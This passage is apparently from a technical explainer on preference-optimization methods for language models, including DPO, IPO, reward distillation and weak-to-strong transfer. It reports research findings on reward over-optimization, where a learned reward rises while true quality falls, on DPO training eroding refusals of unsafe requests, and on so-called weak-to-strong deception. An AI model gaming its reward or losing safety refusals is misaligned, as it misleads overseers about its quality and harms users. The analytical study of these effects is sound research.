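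Fisch and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Every gap can then grow independently, and the DPO loss reaches its minimum only when all of them are infinite. The proof doesn't establish how large the gaps become in a particular training run. Real language models share their weights between responses, so raising one gap can lower another. But these models have billions of parameters and far fewer labels to fit, so Fisch and colleagues expect much the same behavior in practice.

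### Why beta does not set a limit

The coefficient $\beta$ is supposed to keep the policy close to the reference policy. It can do this in the RLHF objective because the reward is fixed and finite, so the penalty for moving further eventually outweighs the additional reward. DPO, however, fits the reward during training. If $h$ is the difference between the two log-ratios, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, which keeps falling as $h$ goes to infinity for every positive $\beta$.

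$\beta$ determines how much the probabilities change for a given loss. Reducing the loss to 0.01 requires an implicit reward gap of 4.6. With $\beta = 1$, this means the probability of the preferred response relative to the other grows by a factor of 100. With $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratios must differ by 46, so the relative probability grows by a factor of about $10^{20}$.

The value of $\beta$ also affects how fast the policy drifts. If $h$ were the only parameter, gradient descent would slow down as the gap grew, until each tenfold increase in the number of steps added only about 2.3 to the gap. This corresponds to a log-ratio change of about 2.3 with $\beta = 1$ and 23 with $\beta = 0.1$. A larger $\beta$ therefore slows the drift without ending it, and only the learning rate and the length of training determine where the policy stops.

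### A bag-of-words example

An infinite gap would be less of a problem if the preferred response always gained the probability that the other one lost. But the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the two, so both can fall. In this example, $\beta = 1$:

| Policy | Preferred response | Rejected response | All other responses | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.693 |
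| Sensible | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.3999 | 0.00017 |
| Degenerate | 0.001 | 0.000000001 | 0.999 | 0.000001 |

The degenerate policy almost never gives the preferred response, yet its loss is lower. In the simplified case of Fisch and colleagues, a policy is optimal if it gives the rejected responses zero probability and the preferred ones any probability above zero. The remaining probability can go to text that never appears in the training data.

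Fisch and colleagues use a bag-of-words model to show how training can end up there. Each word has one weight, and the model draws every word of a response independently, with probability proportional to the exponential of the word's weight. Suppose the vocabulary is "the", "train", "left" and "stopped", all weights start at zero, and the only training pair prefers "the train left" to "the train stopped".

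A gradient step raises a word's weight in proportion to how much more often the word occurs in the preferred response. "Left" gains weight, "stopped" loses the same amount, and the weights of "the" and "train" stay at zero because both responses contain them. But as "left" becomes more probable, the shared words must become less probable.

| Weight of "left" | "the train left" | "the train stopped" | "left left left" | DPO loss ($\beta = 1$) |
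|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.28% | 15% | 0.127 |
| 2 | 0.86% | 0.016% | 47% | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.19% | 0.0005% | 75% | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.0000002% | 96% | 0.00005 |

The preferred response's probability rises slightly at first and then collapses, while the loss falls throughout. Fisch and colleagues prove that in this kind of model, an upper bound on that probability never rises during training. The probability moves to responses that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one.

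The collapse depends on the overlap between the two responses. If they had no words in common and the vocabulary contained only their six words, the preferred response's probability would rise from 0.5% to 3.7% and stay there. Early stopping is therefore a compromise, because a run short enough to prevent the collapse on similar pairs may underfit pairs that differ more.

### Likelihood displacement in language models

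A transformer takes context into account, so it can make "left" more probable after "the train" without affecting the first two words. But preferred responses lose probability in real models too. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the training loss.

They reproduced the effect by using DPO to train models to agree or disagree with a statement, with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but harmless variants such as "yes" took its place.

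The explanation is similar to the one for the bag-of-words case. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its internal state with a vector for that token. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction cancels what the two vectors share, presumably including their negative meaning, and the remaining direction can match "Yes" better than "No". For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES from the model's internal states and find that it identifies the training pairs that contribute most to displacement.

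Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs in which the preferred response refused an unsafe request. The model's refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because training moved probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarizes other explanations of displacement. One is that the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the reference policy is minus a KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. If the reference policy was first finetuned to imitate the preferred responses, their average log-probability should therefore fall as soon as the policy changes. This can't be the whole explanation, since Razin and colleagues also observed displacement in base models without that finetuning. Another explanation is the "squeezing effect", in which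 DPO moves probability from nearly all responses to the one that was already most likely under the model.

The problem also occurs in large models. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reports that under DPO the likelihoods of both preferred and rejected responses fell consistently, even when the preferred responses were of high quality. With long enough training, the policy tended to overfit, and improvement on one benchmark usually came with a decline on another. NVIDIA added a supervised loss on the preferred responses to limit these problems.

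A falling likelihood is not always a bad sign. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues that in open-ended writing the policy may need to move away from both responses to find better ones, but that the decline matters more in mathematics and programming. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations for tool-using agents and found that the sign of the preferred responses' implicit reward was a better guide to choosing a checkpoint than the reward margin or the accuracy. The sign can be used without the missing prompt constant because it only indicates whether a preferred response has become more or less likely than under the reference model.

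### Distilling an explicit reward model

Reward distillation replaces the label with a number. With $\Delta$ and $g$ again standing for the implicit and explicit reward gaps between two responses, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2)\sim\rho}\big[(g - \Delta)^2\big],$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of the training pairs. This is REBEL's squared loss with a fixed dataset and a fixed reference policy. If the reward model scores two responses 2 apart, training stops widening the gap at 2, a preference of 88%.

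Reward targets differ most from DPO on near ties. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) reports that both responses have the same score in about 17% of the preference pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset. DPO still requires one response to be labeled the winner, and it then pushes their implicit rewards apart indefinitely. If those scores were used as the reward, the target gap would be zero.

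Developers train the reward model on the preference data, score all responses once, in parallel, and then train the policy. The reward model can be larger than the policy. The pairs used to train the policy need no preference labels, because swapping the two responses changes the sign of both gaps and leaves the loss unchanged.

In theory, the reward model has the same problem as DPO, because its loss also keeps falling as the gaps between its scores grow. Its scores stay finite because training ends. The advantage is that developers can regularize and test the reward model separately, and once they freeze it, further policy training cannot enlarge the targets. There is also evidence that explicit reward models generalize better than implicit ones.

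### When distillation recovers the regularized optimum

Reward distillation reaches the best policy for the RLHF objective when the training pairs cover all possible responses and the search runs over all possible policies, the two main conditions given in the first section. The theorem of Fisch and colleagues also requires a finite, deterministic reward and a reference policy that gives every response a positive probability. Zero loss on every pair then fixes the ratio between the policy's probabilities for any two responses, which leaves only one possible policy, as in ratio matching.

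Real datasets fall far short of full coverage, typically containing one pair per prompt. Suppose the data for a prompt contain two pairs, A–B and C–D. A perfect fit determines the ratio of A's probability to B's and of C's to D's, but not of A's to C's. Adding the pair B–C would determine that ratio too. Even then, the fit would not determine the four responses' total probability relative to responses the model wasn't trained on.

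### IPO as a constant target

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced as a more robust alternative to DPO, also has a finite target. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, write its loss as

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,$$

where $h$ is again the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and the rejected response. Multiplying $h$ by $\beta$ shows that the target for the implicit reward gap is ½ for every pair. Fisch and colleagues obtain IPO from their own loss by giving the preferred response a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0. The target gap is then 1, and the factor of two disappears if one rescales $\beta$.

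IPO needs no reward model, but it sets the same target for a near tie as for a clear win. Adding a label that confirms a ranking can also shrink the gap IPO learns between the best and worst responses. Suppose labelers prefer B to A and C to B, and the target for $h$ is 1. IPO can fit both pairs exactly, with C two units above A. If the data also contain the pair "C preferred to A", the three targets conflict, because the gap between A and C cannot be 1 if it is the sum of two gaps of 1. The best compromise puts neighboring responses ⅔ apart and C only 4/3 above A. Reward distillation avoids this because its targets are gaps between scores, which always add up.

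### Pessimism and reward ensembles

A finite target is only as good as the reward model. Fisch and colleagues therefore extend their method to a set $S$ of plausible reward models and look for the policy whose worst result under any of them is as good as possible:

$$\max_\pi \min_{r \in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

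Subtracting the reference policy's average reward removes constant differences between the reward models. A small set $S$ of reward models may not contain a good one, while a very large set will contain some model that penalizes any change, so the policy stays at the reference.

Fisch and colleagues prove that the solution has a simple form. Each reward model in $S$ has its own best policy, and the pessimistic choice among these is the one with the smallest forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. In training, they approximate it with the loss

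$$\min_{r \in S} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}(r, \pi) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi).$$

The first term fits whichever reward model is easiest to match, and would not be pessimistic on its own. The second term keeps the policy from giving very low probability to responses that are likely under the reference policy.

Forward KL divergence penalizes driving a response's probability toward zero much more heavily than the usual KL penalty does. Suppose two responses each have a reference probability of 0.5, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001. The usual penalty, averaged over the policy's own responses, is 0.69. It can never exceed $\log 2$, about 0.693, even if the second response's probability falls to zero. The forward KL divergence is already 2.76 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

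With a single reward model, the forward term still has a pessimistic effect, because it lets the policy fit any reward close to that model's scores and favors those that require the policy to change less. The term can also be added directly to the DPO loss, and Fisch and colleagues show in a simplified analysis that this gives DPO a finite optimum. Liu and colleagues' regularized preference optimization is another form of pessimism. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes it as optimizing against an adversarially chosen reward that gives the policy a low value while still fitting the preference data.

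### A test with biased labels

To test whether distillation makes training more robust, Fisch and colleagues created preference data with a misleading pattern. They trained an oracle reward model on the TL;DR summarization data and used it to relabel every pair, so they could measure success with the same reward that produced the labels. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of the pairs where one was at least 10% longer. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs each, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80% in steps of 10 percentage points. All policies and reward models started from PaLM-2-XS, a small Google language model.

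They compared DPO and IPO with four variants:

| Variant | Target | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| d-DPO | Scores of one reward model | No |
| p-DPO | Preference labels | Yes |
| dp-DPO | Scores of one reward model | Yes |
| e-DPO | Scores of five reward models | Yes |

Each of the five reward models for e-DPO was trained on a different subset of the same data, in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time.

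When the longer summary won at most half of the time, against the oracle's tendency, all three distillation variants had a significantly higher oracle reward than DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, d-DPO did best, again with a significantly higher oracle reward than DPO and IPO. DPO with the forward KL penalty but no distillation did no better than the distillation variants, so the finite reward targets seem to have contributed more than the penalty.

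The ensemble succeeded because, on data that favored short summaries, the policy most often matched the reward models trained on subsets that favored long ones, and vice versa. Fisch and colleagues could build such an ensemble because they knew that length was the misleading feature. When they instead used checkpoints from one reward model's training, they saw no improvement. The experiment therefore supports using ensembles against a known bias, but not as general protection against unknown ones.

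On Anthropic's Helpfulness data, without an artificial bias, the differences were small. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, e-DPO beat the supervised finetuned model in 65.8% of comparisons, d-DPO in 65.6% and DPO in 64.2%. In direct comparisons with DPO, e-DPO won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, with the rest tied. d-DPO, which distills a single reward model, did no better than DPO, with each winning 48.2%.

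### Other ways to use reward values

Several other methods from around the same time also train on the size of reward differences. In the table, $\Delta$ and $g$ are the implicit and explicit reward gaps as before, $s(x)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards for prompt $x$, and $\eta$ scales the reward. The table omits constant factors.

| Method | Loss for one pair | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
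| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | Preference labels |
| IPO | $(\Delta - \tfrac12)^2$ | Preference labels |
| Reward distillation | $(\Delta - g)^2$ | Reward scores for any pairs |
| Value-based calibration | $(\Delta - g/s(x))^2$ | Reward scores for several responses per prompt |
| Reward-aware preference optimization | KL divergence between preference probabilities $\sigma(\eta g)$ and $\sigma(\Delta)$ | Reward scores for any pairs |
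| DRDO | Squared error of a separate reward head, plus a preference term | Reward scores and preference labels |

#### Value-based calibration

*Don't Forget Your Reward Values* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) samples several responses per prompt from the supervised finetuned model and scores them. It then divides each reward gap by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards, so that prompts with widely spread rewards don't dominate training. The loss also gives extra weight to the pairs with the largest errors. In experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the method did better on both dialogue and summarization than DPO and other methods that use only the order of the responses.

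The normalization discards the scale of the reward differences, so three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 get the same targets as three with rewards of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02. If the differences in the second group are only noise in the reward model, training amplifies them.

#### DRDO

DRDO, the method of Nath and colleagues, resembles reward distillation but doesn't fit the implicit reward at all. The policy has an additional output layer that predicts rewards, and the squared loss trains this layer's predictions. A second term, based on preference labels, trains the probabilities with which the model writes text:

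$$-\alpha(1-p_w)^\gamma \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{1-\pi(y_l \mid x)}.$$

Here $p_w$ measures how strongly the policy already favors the preferred response, so the term gives less weight to pairs that the policy confidently orders correctly. For a response of realistic length, $\pi(y_l \mid x)$ is close to zero and the denominator is close to 1. The logarithm, as written, therefore mainly rewards a high probability for the preferred response, which DPO does not do. DRDO also needs no reference model.

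Nath and colleagues trained Phi-3-Mini on the TL;DR data and tested it on news articles. GPT-4o preferred DRDO's summaries to e-DPO's in 78% of cases and to DPO's in 81%. When GPT-4o compared each method's summaries with human-written ones, the three methods scored within six percentage points of each other, so the head-to-head results probably overstate the difference in quality. In a small test on 40 prompts, the full method beat a version trained with only the reward loss, 90% to 10%. This fits the design, since the reward loss affects the text only indirectly, through the layers that the reward and text outputs share.

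#### Reward-aware preference optimization

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* introduced reward-aware preference optimization, which converts the explicit reward gap into a preference probability and trains the policy so that its implicit reward gap gives the same probability. An explicit gap of 1, for example, becomes a probability of 73%. As the explicit gap goes to infinity, the probability approaches 100% and the loss approaches that of DPO.

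The soft-label KL loss has the same optimum as the squared loss, $\Delta = \eta g$, but a much smaller gradient when the target and current gaps are both large. If the target is 10 and the current gap is 5, the slope is −5 for the squared loss $\tfrac12(\Delta - g)^2$ and about −0.007 for the KL loss, because both gaps correspond to preference probabilities above 99%.

Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct went through three rounds of this method after DPO. After the first round, its score on IFEval, a test of precise instruction following, rose from 61.7 to 78.2, and its MT-Bench score rose from 7.90 to 8.21. But the developers also used 300,000 training examples instead of 160,000 and relaxed the filtering, so the new loss may not account for all of the improvement.

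A later comparison by Sun and colleagues better isolates the effect of the loss. They used a large reward model to define quality, labeled and scored the training data with it, and trained Llama-3 models offline. The table shows how often the reward model scored the trained model's responses above those of the supervised finetuned model.

| Loss | 8B, chat prompts | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, chat prompts | 70B, AlpacaEval |
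|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 71.6% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| KL loss with soft labels | 69.1% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Squared loss | 63.3% | 62.8% | 72.1% | 73.7% |

Even when the judge itself supplied them, finite reward targets did not improve on DPO overall, and the squared loss was clearly worse. This is consistent with the analysis of DPO's optimum. Sun and colleagues chose hyperparameters and checkpoints by the judge's scores on separate prompts, which can stop DPO long before its policy degenerates. They also paired the best of several responses with a random one, so most labels probably reflected a real difference in quality. Finite targets are more useful when the labels are noisy or biased, or when there is no reliable way to decide when to stop training.

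### What a finite target does not fix

If the reward model is wrong, distillation copies its errors. Sun and colleagues tested the effect of reward model quality in online training, where the policy generates new responses and the reward model scores them. With the judge's own scores and the KL loss, the 70B model beat the supervised finetuned model in 85.7% of comparisons on chat prompts. With a reward model trained on the preference data, the figure was 52.9%. As training with the learned reward model continued, its reward kept rising while the judge's reward fell. In offline distillation, the policy can't search for new responses that the reward model overrates, but wrong scores for responses in the dataset still go undetected.

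A finite target also doesn't determine what happens to responses outside the data. As with REBEL, one pair fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of its two responses, so the distillation loss can be zero even if the preferred response has become 100 times less likely.

Training can move in this direction from the start. On a single pair, the gradients of DPO, IPO and reward distillation are all multiples of the same vector, the gradient of the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. With small enough gradient steps, all three losses move the weights along the same path, except that a loss with a finite target stops when it reaches that target. If the preferred response loses probability before that point, it does so under all three. Razin and colleagues report similar findings for IPO and DPO, and their theoretical analysis also covers REBEL's loss.

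To prevent displacement, a method must act on the probabilities themselves or on the choice of pairs. The forward KL penalty acts on the probabilities, and in Fisch and colleagues' experiments it reduced the fall in likelihood of both preferred and rejected responses. A supervised loss on the preferred responses has a similar purpose, and NVIDIA's developers kept a small one even after switching to finite targets. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations preserved refusals more effectively than adding a supervised loss.

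## Using one model's implicit reward as another model's target

REBEL and reward distillation take their targets from an outside reward. A preference-trained model can supply targets too, because together with its reference policy it defines a score for every response. Let $\pi_T$ be this model, the teacher, and $\pi_{T,\mathrm{ref}}$ its reference policy. The teacher's log-ratio for a response is

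$$\ell_T(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{T,\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

and multiplying it by the teacher's scale $\beta_T$ gives its implicit reward. A second model, the student, then trains towards this value, while the teacher and its reference policy stay frozen.

### REBEL with an implicit reward in the reward slot

In REBEL's loss, the teacher's implicit reward $\beta_T\,\ell_T$ can take the place of the outside reward. The resulting loss is a derivation from the published one, and Gao and colleagues did not test it:

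$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y) - \ell_\theta(x,y')\big] - \beta_T\big[\ell_T(x,y) - \ell_T(x,y')\big]\right)^2$$

Here $\ell_\theta$ is the student's log-ratio against its own previous policy $\pi_t$. Both halves of the loss are now differences between log-ratios, but training changes only the student's. The prompt constants of both models cancel. If the fit is exact, the new policy is

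$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{T,\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\eta\beta_T}.$$

When $\eta\beta_T = 1$, the student multiplies each response's probability by the same factor as the teacher's training did, then normalizes. Because REBEL replaces the reference policy each round, each later round applies the factor again. To copy the teacher's change only once, training has to stop after one round or keep the reference policy fixed.

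*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of reward with a different algorithm. Its method, Direct-OPD, maximizes the teacher's log-ratio with a KL penalty that keeps the student close to its starting policy. The ideal solution has the same form as the equation above, although in practice the method works token by token.

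### Why use a log-ratio as the target

The log-ratio leaves out what the teacher inherited from its reference policy. In the worked example in the first section, training moved the teacher's probabilities for responses A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose A is the best answer and a stronger student already gives the three responses probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Imitating the teacher would lower the student's probability for A to 0.6, while copying the teacher's relative changes would raise it to 0.77 and lower B and C to 0.18 and 0.05.

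Feng and colleagues observed the same contrast in a real model. Their 7-billion-parameter student initially solved 56.7% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The 1.5-billion-parameter teacher solved 51.3% after reinforcement learning, up from 28.5%. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities lowered its score to about 50%, while training it on the log-ratio raised it to 63.1%.

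Subtracting a reference policy is useful only if the remaining difference reflects training for a goal. In *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on log-ratios from nine pairs of models. The student gained 9.8 to 32.2 points when reinforcement learning or supervised finetuning had produced the stronger model of the pair, but much less with four pairs in which the stronger model was simply larger.

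Like the scores of an explicit reward model, log-ratios also distinguish near ties from clear wins, which binary preference labels do not.

Another reason to use a teacher's implicit reward is that the student needs no explicit reward model, but someone must still train the teacher. Zhu and colleagues estimate that training a weak model takes about as much computation as training a reward model of the same size, so the method avoids this computation only if both versions of the teacher already exist.

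Larger savings come from reusing a small model's training for a bigger one. On eight H100 GPUs, Zhu and colleagues' transfer to a 7B model took 54 minutes, compared with 95 to 120 hours for PPO. Neither figure includes training the model that supplied the reward. The method in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) doesn't train the larger model. It applies the log-ratio between two small models while the larger one, a frozen flow model (a generative model that turns noise into data), produces its output.

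### Weak-to-strong preference optimization

Weak-to-strong generalization, which Burns and colleagues described in 2023, is the finding that a strong model finetuned on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker model. Weak-to-strong preference optimization (WSPO), the method of Zhu and colleagues, replaces the labels with the weak model's log-ratio. With $\ell_\theta$ now measured against the strong model's fixed starting policy $\pi_S$, the loss for one response is

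$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WSPO}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\Big(\gamma\,\ell_\theta(x,y) - \ell_T(x,y)\Big)^2,$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The dataset needs only prompts with one response each. Human preferences affect the student only through the weak model, which learned from them earlier.

The coefficient $\gamma$ is the student's KL penalty strength divided by the teacher's. At $\gamma = 1$, the student's log-ratio should equal the teacher's. At 0.1, it should be ten times as large, so a response that became 1.2 times as likely in the teacher should become about 6.2 times as likely in the student. A value above 1 keeps the student closer to its starting policy.

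The factor $1/|y|$ limits the influence of long responses without changing the target. If the student's log-probability is off by 0.01 per token in the same direction, the squared error is 1 for 100 tokens and 100 for 1,000 tokens. Dividing by length reduces these losses to 0.01 and 0.1, so the longer response counts ten times as much instead of a hundred times.

#### Results of the original experiments

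Zhu and colleagues first tested WSPO on a task with a known reward. They trained Qwen2-1.5B with PPO to write news summaries of 20 to 30 tokens, then transferred the change to the 7B base model. The result was similar to running PPO on the 7B model directly. On the HH-RLHF dialogues, they trained the weak model with DPO and used GPT-4o mini as the judge. WSPO had a win rate of 61.8%, compared with 57.8% for DPO and 38.8% for the supervised finetuned model. The standard deviations were between 2 and 4 points.

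In the main experiments, the weak models were trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, and WSPO used $\gamma = 0.1$. The strong models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, the weak Qwen models 1.5 billion, and the weak Llama model 1 billion. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, again judged by GPT-4o mini.

| Model | Qwen2 base | Qwen2-Instruct | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model before DPO | 0.9 | 2.4 | 12.6 |
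| Weak model after DPO | 2.6 | 4.0 | 11.2 |
| Strong model before training | 5.3 | 39.7 | 48.3 |
| Strong model after DPO | 10.7 | 39.3 | 48.2 |
| Strong model after WSPO | 29.0 | 49.6 | 57.2 |

The "base" models had already undergone supervised finetuning before these measurements. Poor tuning of the DPO baseline doesn't seem to explain the gap for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, because none of the six values of $\beta$ tried improved on the model's starting score. Longer answers don't seem to explain it either, because the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 30.7% to 47.0%. Its average on five knowledge and reasoning tests rose by about one point.

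Zhu and colleagues describe the results as an amplification of the weak model's improvement, but they do not explain the amplification. The Llama results make this description doubtful, because the weak model's Arena-Hard score fell after DPO while the student's rose by nine points. Part of the effect may come from the small $\gamma$, which scales up the weak model's change. When Zhu and colleagues used the DPO-trained 7B base model as the teacher for its own starting checkpoint, $\gamma = 1$ gave a win rate of 10.9%, close to DPO's 11.2%, and $\gamma = 0.1$ gave 15.3%. With the 1.5B teacher, the student's win rate was 27.7% under the same judge, Qwen2.5-72B. Scaling therefore accounts for only a small part of WSPO's advantage over DPO.

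The choice of training responses also affects the outcome. Qwen2-7B-Instruct rose from 34.4% to 40.3% when trained on UltraFeedback's rejected responses, and to 45.2% when trained on the preferred ones. An exact fit on every possible response would give the same policy in both cases, so these runs fell some way short of an exact fit.

A later test by other researchers had the opposite result. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* reports that WSPO lowered average scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, from 35.2 to 25.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 26.5 to 18.1 for Llama3-8B-Instruct. In these runs, the training responses came from the 3B weak models instead of the original dataset. WSPO's gains therefore may not carry over to other models and data.

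### Matching single responses or pairs

WSPO matches the log-ratio of each response separately, while REBEL matches the difference between two. The best policy for the teacher's reward satisfies

$$\gamma\,\ell_\theta(x,y) = \ell_T(x,y) - \gamma\log Z'(x), \qquad Z'(x) = \sum_y \pi_S(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\ell_T(x,y)}{\gamma}\right).$$

Subtracting this equation for two responses removes the constant. WSPO's loss instead omits the constant, which is correct only if $Z'(x) = 1$. Training the student cannot change $Z'$, because it depends only on three frozen models. Zhu and colleagues argue that $Z'$ will be close to 1 because the trained policy must be a valid probability distribution, but a language model's probabilities always sum to 1, whatever the value of $Z'$.

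If the student starts from the teacher's reference policy, $Z'$ is exactly 1 when $\gamma = 1$. For this starting policy and a smaller $\gamma$, $Z'$ is above 1 unless the teacher's training changed nothing.

The table below shows the effect in the three-response example. The responses count equally in the training data and have the same length, and the student minimizes the loss as far as its probabilities allow.

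| Response | Student before training | Pairs, $\gamma = 1$ | Single, $\gamma = 1$ | Pairs, $\gamma = 0.1$ | Single, $\gamma = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 77.1% | 75.6% | 95.6% | 85.0% |
| B | 20% | 18.3% | 19.5% | 4.4% | 15.0% |
| C | 10% | 4.6% | 5.0% | 0.002% | 0.01% |

At $\gamma = 1$, $Z'$ is 1.09 and the two losses give similar policies. At $\gamma = 0.1$, $Z'$ is 4.5, so the single-response targets would require probabilities that sum to 4.5, and the compromise between them leaves B more than three times as likely as it should be. If the training data were sampled from the student, the most probable responses would also count most in the loss, and single-response matching would reach the same policy as pairwise matching.

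With one long response per prompt, as in WSPO's data, this conflict doesn't show up in the loss. The student can usually match the target exactly by taking probability from responses outside the data. The training response then becomes $Z'$ times as likely as it would be under the best policy.

The missing constant could be especially harmful when the responses come from the teacher, the trained weak model. The average of $\ell_T$ over these responses is the KL divergence of the teacher from its reference policy, which is positive. Single-response matching therefore makes the teacher's text more likely on average, much as imitation would. This might explain WSPO's poor results in the later test, though no experiment has isolated the cause. A pairwise loss would cancel any increase shared by both responses.

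An advantage of single-response matching is that it sets a target for each response's probability, whereas a pairwise loss can be low even if both responses become less likely. But if DPO made preferred responses less likely in the teacher, their targets are negative and the student learns to make them less likely too.

Zhu and colleagues did not compare the two forms, so their results show that single-response matching can work, but they don't show that the constant is harmless. One could remove the constant by scoring a second response to each prompt, which needs no preference label, or by estimating $Z'$ from samples of the starting policy, as A*-PO does with its own constant.

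### Weak models as labelers

A weak model can also simply label which of two responses is better. If it uses its implicit reward, it labels $y$ as preferred when $\ell_T(x,y) > \ell_T(x,y')$, and the student trains on these labels with DPO. Multiplying all the teacher's log-ratios by the same positive factor changes no label, so neither $\beta_T$ nor $\gamma$ matters. The drawback is that the labels again don't distinguish near ties from clear wins, and DPO's targets have no finite limit.

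In the tests where WSPO fell below its starting models, *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* also reports results for WeakTeacher, a method by Tao and Li in which the weak model labels pairs. WeakTeacher raised the average from 35.2 to 43.5 for Qwen and from 26.5 to 32.6 for Llama. Labels did better than numerical targets in this comparison, but the methods also differ in their data and losses.

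The paper's own method, ConG, did better still, with averages of 52.7 and 41.6. It uses the log-ratio to generate training responses rather than to score them. At each token, it combines the weak model's log-ratio and ordinary log-probability, which favors text with a high implicit reward. ConG first trains the student to imitate these responses, then trains it with DPO, using them as the preferred responses and the student's own samples as the rejected ones.

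Other labeling methods give up some of the advantages of an implicit reward. Some pipelines in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) train a second explicit reward model on the weak model's labels before training the strong model, so they still need a separate reward model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a baseline that scores responses by averaging the log-probabilities of several weak models, then runs DPO on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. The baseline doesn't subtract a reference policy's log-probability, so the score also reflects how common a text is. It also favors short responses, because each additional token lowers the log-probability.

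*Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studied what strong models learn from weak models' labels when a second objective conflicts with those labels. A weak model trained on 4,000 human-labeled pairs about harmlessness, then labeled another 4,000 for a strong model. In some runs, the strong model also trained on pairs about helpfulness. The researchers took the test cases that the strong model got right without this second objective but wrong with it, and measured the share in which a strong model trained on human labels was at least 75% confident in the right answer and the weak model was not.

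When students were trained on the weak model's probabilities, this share was around 20% or more, and above 50% for some pairs of models. It generally grew with the gap in ability between the weak model and the student. The same pattern appeared when students were trained on only the preferred order, so reducing the target to a binary label does not remove the problem. Training only on correct, high-confidence labels did not help, but putting a model of intermediate strength between the two helped somewhat.

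Yang and colleagues call this "weak-to-strong deception". Their measure records where errors occur, so it cannot show an intention to deceive. A simpler explanation for some of the errors is that weak labels give the least guidance on cases the weak model doesn't understand.

### A badly scaled teacher

A teacher's log-ratios can rank responses correctly and still be far too large or too small. Their size depends on the reward and on the strength of the KL penalty in the teacher's training. Feng and colleagues point out that neither can be recovered from the two checkpoints. For a DPO-trained teacher, the size also depends on when training stopped. With $\beta = 0.1$, continuing training until a pair's loss falls from 0.01 to 0.001 widens the log-ratio gap from 46 to 69. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the student's target for the gap would grow from 460 to 690.

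Tuning $\gamma$ can correct an error in scale only if the error is the same for every prompt. If the teacher overfitted some prompts and barely learned others, each prompt would need its own scale.

Feng and colleagues found that the best KL penalty differed across teacher-student pairs, so they adjust it during training. They raise it when the teacher's average log-ratio on the student's likely tokens is positive and lower it when the average is negative.

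### A mismatched reference policy

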